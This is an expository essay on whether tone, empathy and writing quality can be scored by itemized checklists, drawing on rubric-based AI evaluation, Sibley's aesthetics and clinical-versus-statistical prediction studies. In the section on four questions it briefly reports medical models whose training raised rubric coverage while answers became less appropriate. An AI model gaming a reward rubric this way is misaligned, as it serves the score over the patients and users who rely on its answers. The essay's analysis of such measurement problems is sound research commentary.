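# Whether tone, empathy and writing quality can be broken into checklist items

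## What it means to break a quality into checklist items

Raters can score the quality of an essay, a counselling session or a chatbot's reply holistically or with a checklist. In holistic scoring, a rater gives the whole response a single score, called a holistic rating, or a global rating in medicine and counselling. In checklist scoring, the rater marks each stated requirement as met or not met and combines the marks into a total. Checklists suit qualities that have obvious parts. It is less clear whether they suit warmth, grace or good writing, since readers can agree that a letter is warm without being able to say which sentences made it so.

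Analytic rating lies between a single overall score and a checklist. The rater scores each aspect of the text separately, such as organization or grammar, usually on a scale with several levels. Exam boards in England typically mark essays this way, as Walland (2022) explains in *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*. Walland also quotes an opposing view from the writing-assessment scholar Liz Hamp-Lyons, that a text has qualities "greater than the sum of the text's countable elements" and that only carefully chosen and trained readers can recognize them.

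*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) notes that writers on essay scoring and AI evaluation use these terms inconsistently. Many educators reserve "rubric" for a guide that describes several levels of performance on each criterion, while AI papers often mean a plain list of yes-or-no requirements. In the broad sense, a rubric is any written scoring guide, and a criterion, or item, is one requirement in it. A criterion is atomic when it tests a single thing. A checklist is a set of yes-or-no criteria whose results are combined into a score. Raters may also have a reference response (a model answer to judge others against) or exemplars (sample responses that illustrate a score level). The rater may be a person or an LLM judge (a large language model that scores or compares responses).

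Judges can also compare responses without scoring them. In comparative judgement, they see two responses side by side and choose the better one. A statistical model, commonly the Bradley–Terry model, then converts many choices into a ranking. The tutorial *Comparative Judgement for advancing research in applied linguistics* presents this as a holistic way to measure things that are hard to define. Walland asked fifteen examiners of GCSE English Language, an exam pupils in England take at about sixteen, to judge 100 pairs of essays each. One found it liberating to rely on gut reaction and professional judgement. Others disliked having no record of how judges reached their decisions, and one doubted that parents would be happy to hear that their child's result was based on a gut feeling.

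### From verdicts to a score

A checklist yields a column of verdicts, and an aggregation rule turns the column into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum. Let sᵢ be 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be a positive weight for the importance of that criterion. Then

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and S runs from 0 (nothing met) to 1 (everything met). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this formula with lists of 7 to 20 items written for each prompt. They gave an "essential" item a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. Summing or averaging is still the default in AI work, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

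A rule of this kind is called additive aggregation, and it lets success on one criterion offset failure on another. With the weights just given, a response that misses an essential item can more than recover the loss by meeting four optional ones. That may be harmless in judging prose, but it looks worse in medicine, where *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) objects that points earned elsewhere should not make up for missing an emergency. Conjunctive aggregation prevents such offsetting within a group of criteria by giving credit only if the response meets all of them. If the rule then adds up the groups, success in one group can still offset failure in another.

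In whole-list scoring, a judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall score without adding up items. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, because the judge decides internally how much each criterion counts. Good results from this method are evidence that criteria help a judge, but not that quality is additive.

AI developers want itemized criteria partly because people can audit them. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) counts grading as auditable when someone can check the standard, how it was applied to each answer, and the final decision. If a grader records only which answer they prefer, others can check only the decision. Developers can also use criteria as training rewards. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, they train a language model to raise the score that a judge gives it against a rubric.

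### An invented example: two replies about a dog

Suppose a person tells a chatbot that their dog Biscuit has died, after fourteen years of meeting them at the door every evening. The case and its numbers are invented. Reply A reads: "I am sorry for the loss of your dog. You have my sympathy. How are you feeling at this time? You may wish to consider a pet bereavement group." Reply B reads: "Oh, I'm so sorry. Fourteen years of Biscuit at the door, and now she's gone." A grader checks each reply against four items, and a group of readers separately rates each reply as a whole.

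| Invented data | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Names the loss | 1 | 1 |
| Expresses sympathy | 1 | 1 |
| Asks an open question | 1 | 0 |
| Offers a suggestion | 1 | 0 |
| Checklist score, equal weights | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Readers' overall rating | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The natural response is to adjust the weights, and it cannot work. Reply A meets every item, so its score is 1 whatever the weights are. Reply B scores (w₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄). The gap between them is

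S(A) − S(B) = (w₃ + w₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

which is above zero for any positive weights. Shrinking w₃ and w₄ brings the replies closer to a tie and never puts B ahead. Conjunctive grouping does no better, because A passes every group that B passes.

Reply A's position is called Pareto dominance, which means being at least equal on every item and better on at least one. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used it to decide which of two essays was better on a set of separate scores. They chose it as a conservative test because it requires no assumption about how to weigh one criterion against another. It does assume that the list leaves out nothing important and that meeting an item never makes a response worse. Reply A breaks the first assumption and perhaps the second.

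So the grader has to change something other than the weights. The grader could add a fifth item, such as "responds to the details this person gave", which B meets and A does not. If each old item has a weight of 1, the new one needs a weight above 2 to outweigh the question and the suggestion together. A penalty for stock phrasing, subtracted from A's total, would also have to be above 2.

Items may also interact. In so short a reply, a question or a suggestion may help on its own, while both together read like a form. No weighted sum of the separate items can express that. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) makes the related argument that, in rubric rewards generally, a flat weighted list treats criteria as an unordered checklist and ignores the dependencies among them.

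Or the grader could combine the checklist score with the readers' overall rating. Weighting the two equally gives both replies 0.7, so B wins only if the overall rating carries more than half the weight.

Of these repairs, adding a new item most raises the question of how much the checklist still contributes. A rater can more or less check the item "Responds to the details this person gave". Adding "Sounds warm" would also restore the right order, but a rater who can answer that has already made the overall judgement, so the checklist only restates it.

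### Four questions that are easy to run together

The example shows only that one list of four items ranks two replies in the wrong order. People draw much larger conclusions from such cases, both for and against checklists, and they tend to mix up questions that need different evidence.

A checklist is sufficient for a quality if any response that meets every item must have that quality. One counterexample, such as reply A, shows that a particular list is not sufficient. Showing that no possible list is sufficient takes an argument about the quality itself.

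A checklist predicts overall ratings if its item scores match them across many responses. A single awkward case hardly affects this, so the four-item list could misjudge Biscuit's obituary and still correlate well with readers' ratings over a thousand replies. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared rubrics with comparative judgement on legal work, points out that each method is itself a definition of quality. If a checklist disagrees with overall ratings, the ratings could therefore be wrong.

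That is a reason to ask whether item scores predict outcomes, such as a patient's recovery or a change in a client's drinking, and not only ratings. But Yang and colleagues observe that a strong legal brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win on favourable law, so a scoring method that closely predicted victories might be measuring the facts of the case rather than the quality of the writing.

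Checklist items may stop tracking quality once someone optimizes for them. Reply A is what a writer might produce after seeing the list. Something similar can happen in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes medical models whose answers covered more of a rubric but became less appropriate.

A yes to one question is only weak evidence for a yes to another. A checklist might predict outcomes well even if satisfying every item guarantees nothing, and it may stop predicting them well once people start trying to satisfy it.

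### Halo effects and agreement statistics

Much of the evidence on prediction consists of agreement figures, which are harder to interpret because of the halo effect, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to influence the scores given to separate aspects. For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same Belgian college instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other, and showed each of 118 students one of the interviews. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group was split about evenly on his accent, which irritated the great majority of the cold group.

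Another 34 students watched the tapes without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both, so the difference did not come from his appearance on screen. The raters in the main experiment were unaware that how much they liked him had influenced their ratings. Those who saw the cold interview even reported the reverse, that his irritating features had made them like him less.

When people mark writing, one overall impression may drive their scores for separate aspects. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of second-language assessment, the human rater's overall scores correlated with reference scores for three aspects at 0.75 to 0.76, while the rater's own scores for those aspects correlated at 0.70 to 0.74. The gap is small, and real correlations between the aspects could account for some of it. Still, if one impression drives all the item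 scores, ten items provide much less information than ten independent items would. Their total may also closely match the same rater's overall rating partly because both reflect that impression.

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same scores to the same material. It can be high even when raters are scoring the wrong thing, such as length or neat presentation. Raw percentage agreement is a poor measure of reliability because it includes agreement by chance. Two people who each say yes at random 10% of the time will agree on about 82% of cases.

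Kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It can be very low when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but kappa was 0.027.

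Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and its values are read much like kappa's. It works with any number of raters, many kinds of scale and missing data. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two raters agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, but alpha is only 0.095. Both raters mostly chose the same answer, so chance would have produced nearly as much agreement.

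The intraclass correlation estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from real differences between responses rather than from raters and noise. A common guideline, repeated in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, rates values below 0.5 as poor and values above 0.9 as excellent. The value depends heavily on whether it describes one rater or an average of several. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The correlation was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the mean of all 17. The intraclass correlation can measure either consistency, which ignores one rater being uniformly harsher than another, or absolute agreement, which counts that difference. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing both, since a higher value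 for consistency than for absolute agreement is a sign of systematic bias.

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same responses. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's and Kendall's are the common versions. Huynh and colleagues preferred Kendall's because human and LLM raters often use a scale differently even when they rank responses alike.

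A pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons in which a given response, or the one that should be better, wins. Random guessing would give 0.5. If there are no ties and every pair is counted, Kendall's correlation is twice the win rate minus 1, so a win rate of 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5.

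## Frank Sibley's argument that no list of features guarantees grace or delicacy

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley made the best-known argument that no list of plain features could guarantee a quality like grace. He was writing about art criticism and everyday remarks on vases, faces and sunsets, and he based his argument on how people use words such as "delicate", "balanced" and "moving".

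Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a novel has a great many characters, or that a painting is mostly pale blue and green with kneeling figures in the foreground. It takes what Sibley calls taste to tell that a poem is tightly knit, that a picture lacks balance, or that a novel's characters never come to life. He uses the word to mean an ability to notice such qualities, whether or not one likes them. A person can have perfect eyesight and still fail to see that something is graceful. Sibley calls a term aesthetic if applying it requires taste, and non-aesthetic otherwise.

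People explain aesthetic remarks by pointing to non-aesthetic features. They might say that one picture is delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines, or that another lacks balance because one group of figures stands far off to the left in bright light. Sibley accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on such features, and that it is normally fair to ask which ones. But he denies that any set of them guarantees that a work has a particular aesthetic quality.

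### Why a longer list does not help

Any shape with four equal sides and four right angles is a square. Few people would expect "graceful" to have such a definition, since different things are graceful for different reasons. But many ordinary words are looser than "square" and still have some conditions for their use, so Sibley has to show that aesthetic terms differ from those words too.

Sibley mainly compares words like "delicate" with "intelligent". No list of what makes a person intelligent could be complete, but it would include grasping instructions, mastering facts and solving chess problems. Each of these can count only in favour of calling someone intelligent, and when a person has enough of them, it becomes absurd to deny that she is. Sibley finds nothing similar with "delicate". A vase may be pale pink, a little curved and lightly mottled, but no number of such details guarantees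 that it is delicate.

Sibley argues that grace does not fit even the looser type of concept that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had called defeasible. Offer and acceptance, for example, make a contract unless something voids it, such as fraud, duress or lunacy, and the list of things that could void it stays open. Defeasible concepts still have sufficient conditions of a sort, because once a lawyer knows that nothing voids the contract, offer and acceptance are enough. But someone who is told that a figure has every feature people associate with grace and no awkward angle anywhere can still reasonably wonder whether it is graceful.

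Some features can still rule a quality out. A painting that consists only of a bar or two of very pale blue and grey on a fawn ground cannot be garish, and anyone who expects it to be has not understood the word. Other features typically count for or against a quality. People say that someone is graceful because she is so light, or in spite of her heavy build, and it would be odd to swap "because" and "in spite of". A scoring guide could therefore reasonably give the fawn painting no marks for garishness, or add a point for lightness when scoring grace.

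The features typical of delicacy are also typical of failed attempts at it. Pale colour, slimness and a lack of sharp contrast are just as typical of things that are insipid, anaemic or washed out. A picture may even have all the usual features of vigour yet have no particular character. In Sibley's best example, a successful picture in the manner of Degas and a failed one may share more listable features with each other than either shares with a successful Fragonard.

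Sibley thinks a more detailed list would not help either. People who call a picture delicate because of its pale colour mean that particular pale colour, in that place, beside those other colours. The same shade may make one picture delicate and spoil another. Naming every shade and curve, or replacing names with thousands of physical samples, would therefore not supply the missing conditions. The quality depends on the whole combination, and a slight change to one part may ruin it.

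Sibley's claim that no list of features guarantees grace or delicacy is the least secure step in his argument. He supports it with examples, which cannot show that every possible description would fail. An opponent could reply that a sufficient description would include relations among the parts, and that no one has written it down only because it is too long.

### Dependence without deduction

The reply has some force, because Sibley agrees that nothing mysterious is added to the shapes and colours. Philosophers usually express this dependence as supervenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, it implies that two things which differ aesthetically must also differ in some non-aesthetic way, and that a thing cannot change aesthetically while staying the same in every other respect. Write N(x) for the complete non-aesthetic description of an object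 x, and let A(x) be 1 if x is delicate and 0 if it is not. Then

if N(x) = N(y), then A(x) = A(y)

In mathematical terms, A is a function of N. A rule that a rater could use has to do more. It needs a description D, short enough to apply to objects that nobody has judged yet, such that

if D(x) is true, then A(x) = 1, for every possible x

Delicacy supervenes on an object's other features, meaning only that an exact duplicate of a delicate vase must also be delicate. To use that guarantee, someone must first have looked at the original and seen that it was delicate. So a quality can depend entirely on features without anyone being able to deduce it from a list of them. An opponent could reply that a catalogue of every possible delicate object would give a sufficient condition for delicacy. Such a catalogue might exist, but its author would have needed taste to compile it.

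The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers of art accept that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features and that no useful laws connect them, but disagree about why there are no such laws. The entry favours an explanation from Hume and Kant. On this view, judgements of taste are essentially subjective, so they are subject to different constraints from judgements about size or colour, and there is no reason to expect laws linking the two.

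Descriptions cannot settle whether a work is graceful or delicate, but Sibley says critics use them to get other people to look. A critic might point out how small Icarus is in Breughel's painting, and how the ploughman in the foreground keeps working without noticing the fall. Critics also name the quality, use a metaphor, ask how flat the picture would be if a certain yellow were lighter, repeat the point in other words, or sweep an arm. If the listener still does not see the quality, the critic can only try again or decide that the listener is missing something. Ten years earlier, the philosopher Arnold Isenberg had called critics' reasons "directions for perceiving", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009).

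Written criteria could serve the same purpose for a rater. A list that draws attention to the ploughman may improve the rater's judgement of the whole painting even if no one adds up the items.

### General merits

Sibley did allow general reasons at a higher level, where aesthetic qualities support an overall verdict. "Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic" (1965) distinguishes such verdicts from both aesthetic and non-aesthetic judgements. "General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics" then argues that some aesthetic qualities, including grace, balance, dramatic intensity and being comic, have a positive value by default. "It is good because it is comic" therefore makes sense on its own, while "It is good because it is yellow", or because it lasts twelve minutes, makes no sense until someone explains the connection.

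Comic touches normally count as a merit, but they may damage a particular work, and the critic then has to explain how the merit became a defect. Jovanović (2015), in *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons*, doubts that citing such a quality gives a complete reason even when it does count as a merit, since a listener can always ask for clarification or point to a similar case that the critic judged differently. Jovanović sees the connection between such qualities and value as more like an implication of ordinary speech. Calling a poem lyrically pure normally suggests that the speaker admires it for that, but the speaker can cancel the suggestion.

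This concession helps checklist writers less than it seems to. "Is graceful" may nearly always deserve a point, but a rater still needs taste to judge whether it applies. The item "sounds warm" had the same drawback in the case of Biscuit's death.

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley held that there are exactly three primary criteria of aesthetic value: unity, complexity and intensity. On Jovanović's account of this view, increasing one without decreasing the others always makes a work better. Sibley objected that works of art are organic wholes whose qualities interact, often unpredictably, so a work's value is not the sum of the values of its parts. Even if a novel is psychologically persuasive, epic in scope and politically insightful, we cannot infer that it is good.

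Beardsley's claim may be true and still not help a rater much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on aesthetic judgement notes that even if intensity is always a merit, there are no laws about what makes a thing intense. If Beardsley is right, he has tied aesthetic qualities to verdicts, but the qualities remain as loosely tied to plain features as Sibley found them. Beardsley also proposed narrower canons for particular styles of art. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics*, these are defeasible, so humour earns a work some praise, but other qualities may outweigh it.

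Two later philosophers developed weaker principles of this sort. Stephen Davies restricted them to types of work, so that a feature might improve Hollywood Westerns without improving films in general. John Bender proposed that works with a given feature tend to be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against Davies that narrowing the type reduces counterexamples but doesn't guarantee removing them all. Bender's version is harder to refute because a tendency can hold despite counterexamples.

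Against both, the entry argues that critics could discover such a principle only by first judging many works good without it, and that the principle can then be no sounder than those judgements. The entry is right about the order of discovery, but the principle could be sounder than the individual judgements because drawing on many of them may average out their random errors, much as the mean mark of seventeen law professors was more reliable than one professor's mark. Averaging would not remove an error that all the judges shared.

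### Categories and easy cases

Davies's restriction to types fits well with an argument from Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Walton imagines an art form called guernicas. Guernicas all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but their surfaces bulge from the wall in different ways, like relief maps. People who see Picasso's picture as a painting find it violent and dynamic, and they don't notice its flatness because nearly all paintings are flat. People who saw it as a guernica would find it cold and lifeless, or perhaps restful, because it would be flat while the others bulged.

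Walton argues that people who see *Guernica* as violent and dynamic are right, because Picasso meant to make a painting and his society had a settled practice of painting and none of making guernicas. No one could learn those facts from the canvas. If Walton is right, N(x) has to include an object's history as well as its appearance (which some philosophers dispute), and no list of visible features is complete. How an animal looks also depends on what people compare it with. Shetland ponies look charming and Clydesdales look lumbering to people who see both as horses, but a large Shetland may look lumbering to someone comparing it with other Shetlands. Letters seem to work in a similar way, since a sentence that is warm in a letter from a bank might be chilly in one from a sister.

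Other critics challenged Sibley's starting point, the distinction between aesthetic and non-aesthetic terms. Ted Cohen argued in 1973 that Sibley had no workable way of drawing it, since even a word like "graceful" has easy uses that call for no special sensitivity. Sibley had partly admitted this, since he thought that moving from "bright colours" to "gay", or from "reds and yellows" to "warm", hardly counts as exercising taste.

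Cohen's objection is serious for a theory of what all aesthetic terms have in common. It is less damaging to the claim about lists, which requires only that raters can mark some items without judging the quality in question, but not others. This difference can be one of degree, and it can fall in different places for different words.

Peter Kivy disputed the claim itself, arguing that some aesthetic terms do have conditions in some of their uses. "Unified" is a plausible case. If a composer derives every theme in a movement from one short motif, that looks like reason enough to call the movement unified, although a defender of Sibley could answer that such a movement may still sprawl. Sibley had allowed a few exceptions, which he considered marginal. Other things being equal, thinner glass is more delicate, and a face with one eye red and rheumy, the other missing, and a greenish pallor may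 have to be ugly. If Kivy is right, exceptions are common enough that we have to consider each term separately. A list might then be enough to guarantee unity in some kinds of music even if no list could guarantee grace.

### "Warm", "tactful" and other thick concepts

Words such as "tactful" and "cruel", and "warm" when said of a person or a letter, both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call the concepts behind them thick, in contrast to thin ones like "good". Sibley's argument does not automatically extend to these words. He counted "discourteous", like "intelligent", among the words that do have conditions, so on his view enough facts about a person's conduct could settle that it was discourteous.

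John McDowell made a different argument in 1981. An outsider who does not understand why a community cares about tact might read neutral descriptions of many tactful acts. In these, one person kept quiet, another told a small lie, and a third spoke up at once. McDowell claims that the acts need not share anything neutral words can capture, and that only someone who sees the point of tact can see what unites them. The outsider may therefore have no idea how to classify the next act.

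The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces this idea to Aristotle, who thought that moral generalizations hold only for the most part and that judging particular cases depends on perception.

Later philosophers call the absence of a common descriptive pattern shapelessness. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who thinks a thick concept cannot be separated into a description and an evaluation must also accept that evaluative concepts are shapeless. Accepting shapelessness then commits them to a radical holism, on which what a feature contributes can change from case to case.

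Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They begin with how descriptive information changes people's moral judgements. People who hear that someone broke a promise think the act was wrong. When they learn that it was necessary to save a life, they decide it was right. If they then learn that many more people died as a result, they go back to thinking it was wrong.

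The three philosophers can accept that the same fact may count for an act in one case and against it in another, but they insist that the cases as a whole have a pattern. People learn a word like "tactful" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones. If the examples had nothing descriptive in common, there would be nothing to learn from them, and nothing would make the next use of the word correct or incorrect.

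Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, traces their objection to the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. Tsu does not find the objection compelling and thinks the shapelessness thesis could still be true. A follower of McDowell could reply that learners do pick up something, the point of tact, which guides them in new cases.

Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, doubts that shapelessness has much to do with values, since more general factors can explain it. Souvenirs, for example, share no physical features, but no one finds this puzzling, because they are alike in why people keep them.

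The argument from learning gives good reason to think there is some regularity, since people who have learned "tactful" largely agree about acts they have never come across. But their agreement is no reason to think the regularity is short or that anyone can write it down, just as people can recognize a friend's face without being able to list what distinguishes it.

How much of the pattern a list captures also depends on the terms allowed in it. An item such as "Spoke for less than a minute" captures very little of tact. "Avoided the subject she found painful" captures much more, but a rater must already understand something about her to mark it.

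### Getting it right without taste

Sibley imagines a man who has no sensitivity to qualities like delicacy and would rather not reveal it. By careful observation, the man works out rules for when people call an object delicate, and with some shrewd guessing he often says the right thing. Sibley insists that this man has not seen that anything is delicate. If someone falsely told him that an object was delicate and invented an explanation, he would not detect the deception.

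That seems right as a point about understanding, but it doesn't settle how often the man judges correctly. Sibley adds that the man "might as easily have been wrong as right". Read as an estimate of accuracy, this conflicts with the admission that he is often right, and Sibley gives no evidence for it. Sibley's argument denies that any such rules are sufficient for delicacy, but rules that aren't sufficient may still predict it well. If the man's rules are right about ninety vases in a hundred, the other ten may include several counterexamples to sufficiency, but an antique dealer might still find the rules useful.

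The dealer would have to watch where the vases came from, because artists can copy the features the rules rely on. The painter of the failed Degas in Sibley's example was presumably trying for pale colour and light line. These features may be a fairly good sign of delicacy while few artists copy them, but once many novices do, they will turn up in more insipid pictures, and rules based on them will be wrong more often.

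## Simple sums that predict outcomes better than expert judgement

Sibley's man without taste often judges delicacy correctly because he follows rules. Psychologists have tested rules of this kind since the 1920s, mostly on questions whose right answers later become known. The results are the strongest evidence for adding up components.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest test they know of, which was about parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess recorded 21 facts about each of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences. He then counted how many of each person's facts experts considered favourable or unfavourable, which amounts to a checklist with equal weights.

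Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Two of them were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists also declined to judge some doubtful cases, while the count covered everyone.

### Meehl's comparison and the studies after it

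The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected such studies in a 1954 book, which Pollock excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. They compared clinical prediction, in which a person combines the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. Meehl found 16 to 20 comparisons, depending on how strict the selection criteria were, and the statistical method did about as well or better in all but one. Grove and Meehl later counted the exception as a tie because its statistics were inflated.

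In one of these studies, a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors made their own predictions using the same two numbers, along with an interview, personality and interest tests, and an eight-page form that each student had filled in. For the men, the clerk's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.45 and the counsellors' at 0.35. For the women, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.69. With only 73 men, the difference of 0.10 is uncertain, but the results show no sign that the extra information helped.

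Meehl was cautious in his conclusions. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis. He knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested an equation on the same people they used to fit it, which makes the equation look more accurate than it is.

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published in full a much larger meta-analysis that largely confirmed his conclusion. Grove and Meehl's summary covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted a study as a tie unless one method beat the other by at least the difference between 50% and 60% correct predictions, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties. The clinicians usually had more information than the formula, and their experience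 made little or no difference.

In nearly half of the studies, formulas only matched the experts, though they cost less to use. Formulas therefore don't usually beat experts by a wide margin.

Checklist items may interact, with one changing the effect of another. In the meta-analysis, formulas that allowed for this predicted better than plain sums on average, but most of that advantage came from a single large study. Without that study, the difference was about two percentage points in correct predictions.

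### Formulas built from a clinician's own judgements

A formula may predict outcomes better than an expert because it uses facts about past outcomes that the expert never saw. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg removed that advantage by building formulas from the experts' judgements alone.

The data came from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire, to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern of scores, so adding up single scores ought to work badly.

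For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical formula's results at 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on for 86% of the psychologists. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time.

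The gain is small, but the mathematics shows where it comes from. Goldberg used these equations:

psychologist's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G·Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ is how closely a weighted sum reproduces the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the part of the ratings and the part of the diagnoses that the sums leave unexplained, so it measures any skill at reading patterns that a sum cannot express.

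For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The psychologist's accuracy is 77% of that, about 0.24, plus about 0.05 from reading patterns.

The formula left out the little real skill these psychologists had at reading patterns, but it also recovered the 0.07 or so that they had lost by departing from their own weights. Goldberg blames the departures on unreliability, because a clinician "has his days" and gets bored, tired or ill. Some departures may instead have come from consistent but mistaken theories about patterns, and the formula would remove those just as well.

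Averaging many judges also helps, as it did with the law professors' marks. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula imitating that mean did slightly worse, at 0.33, so a sum that beats one rater may not beat a panel. However, adding three of the questionnaire scores and subtracting two others did beat the panel, with a correlation of 0.44. Averaging would have removed most of the random error, so the psychologists probably also shared some wrong ideas about which scores mattered.

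### Equal weights and random weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how much the weights matter. He and Bernard Corrigan had chosen weights at random, 10,000 times for each dataset. They fixed only the direction of each variable, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every variable the same weight. The table shows correlations with the true outcome for four of Dawes's comparisons. The last column shows the results for weights that researchers fitted on some cases and tested on others.

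| Outcome to predict | Human judges (average) | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

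The Oregon data covered 111 psychology graduate students. The equal-weight sum combined an admissions test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's earlier college. It correlated with the faculty's later ratings at 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated with them at 0.19, but Dawes could use only 23 students for that comparison, so the committee may have predicted better than this figure suggests.

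Fitted weights predicted much better than equal weights for the psychiatric patients, with 861 cases and 11 variables, but worse at Illinois, with 90 students and 10 variables. Dawes advises having 15 or 20 cases for each variable before trusting fitted weights over equal ones, because small samples give unstable weights.

A simple sum can predict well even when a quality depends on combinations of features. In the study of ellipses, researchers calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, elongation and greyness in pairs and adding the products, so no feature had an effect on its own. A plain sum of the three features still correlated with the values at 0.97. The sum worked because more of any feature always raised the value, whatever the other features were. Dawes calls such a relationship conditionally monotone, and it is the main condition for a sum to work well.

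Sibley's pale colour, which helps one picture and spoils another, breaks this condition. A sum may still predict well if such reversals are uncommon.

### A worked example

Dawes describes one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, which ranks the first applicant higher only because test scores are larger numbers than grades. Both measures need to be on a common scale before they are added.

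Suppose that applicants average 650 on the test and 3.5 in grades, with standard deviations of 100 and 0.25. (These four figures are invented.) Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives

first applicant: (750 − 650)/100 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.25 = 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2

second applicant: (680 − 650)/100 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.25 = 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1

The second applicant now has the higher total. Doubling the test's weight changes the totals to 1.2 and 1.4 but not the order. The test would need about 2.3 times the weight of grades to reverse it. Rough weights often suffice because a wide range of weights produces much the same ranking.

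Suppose a committee member wants to apply the equal-weight rule exactly, but their impression of each applicant varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 on this scale. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that person will put the first applicant ahead about 26% of the time, which the sum never does.

### Choosing what to look at

Dawes argues that simple sums predict better than experts because people are good at choosing and coding relevant information but bad at combining it. He quotes the advice he and Corrigan gave earlier, to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

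His best illustration is a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined biopsies, coded several features of each and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the doctors' coded features did predict survival.

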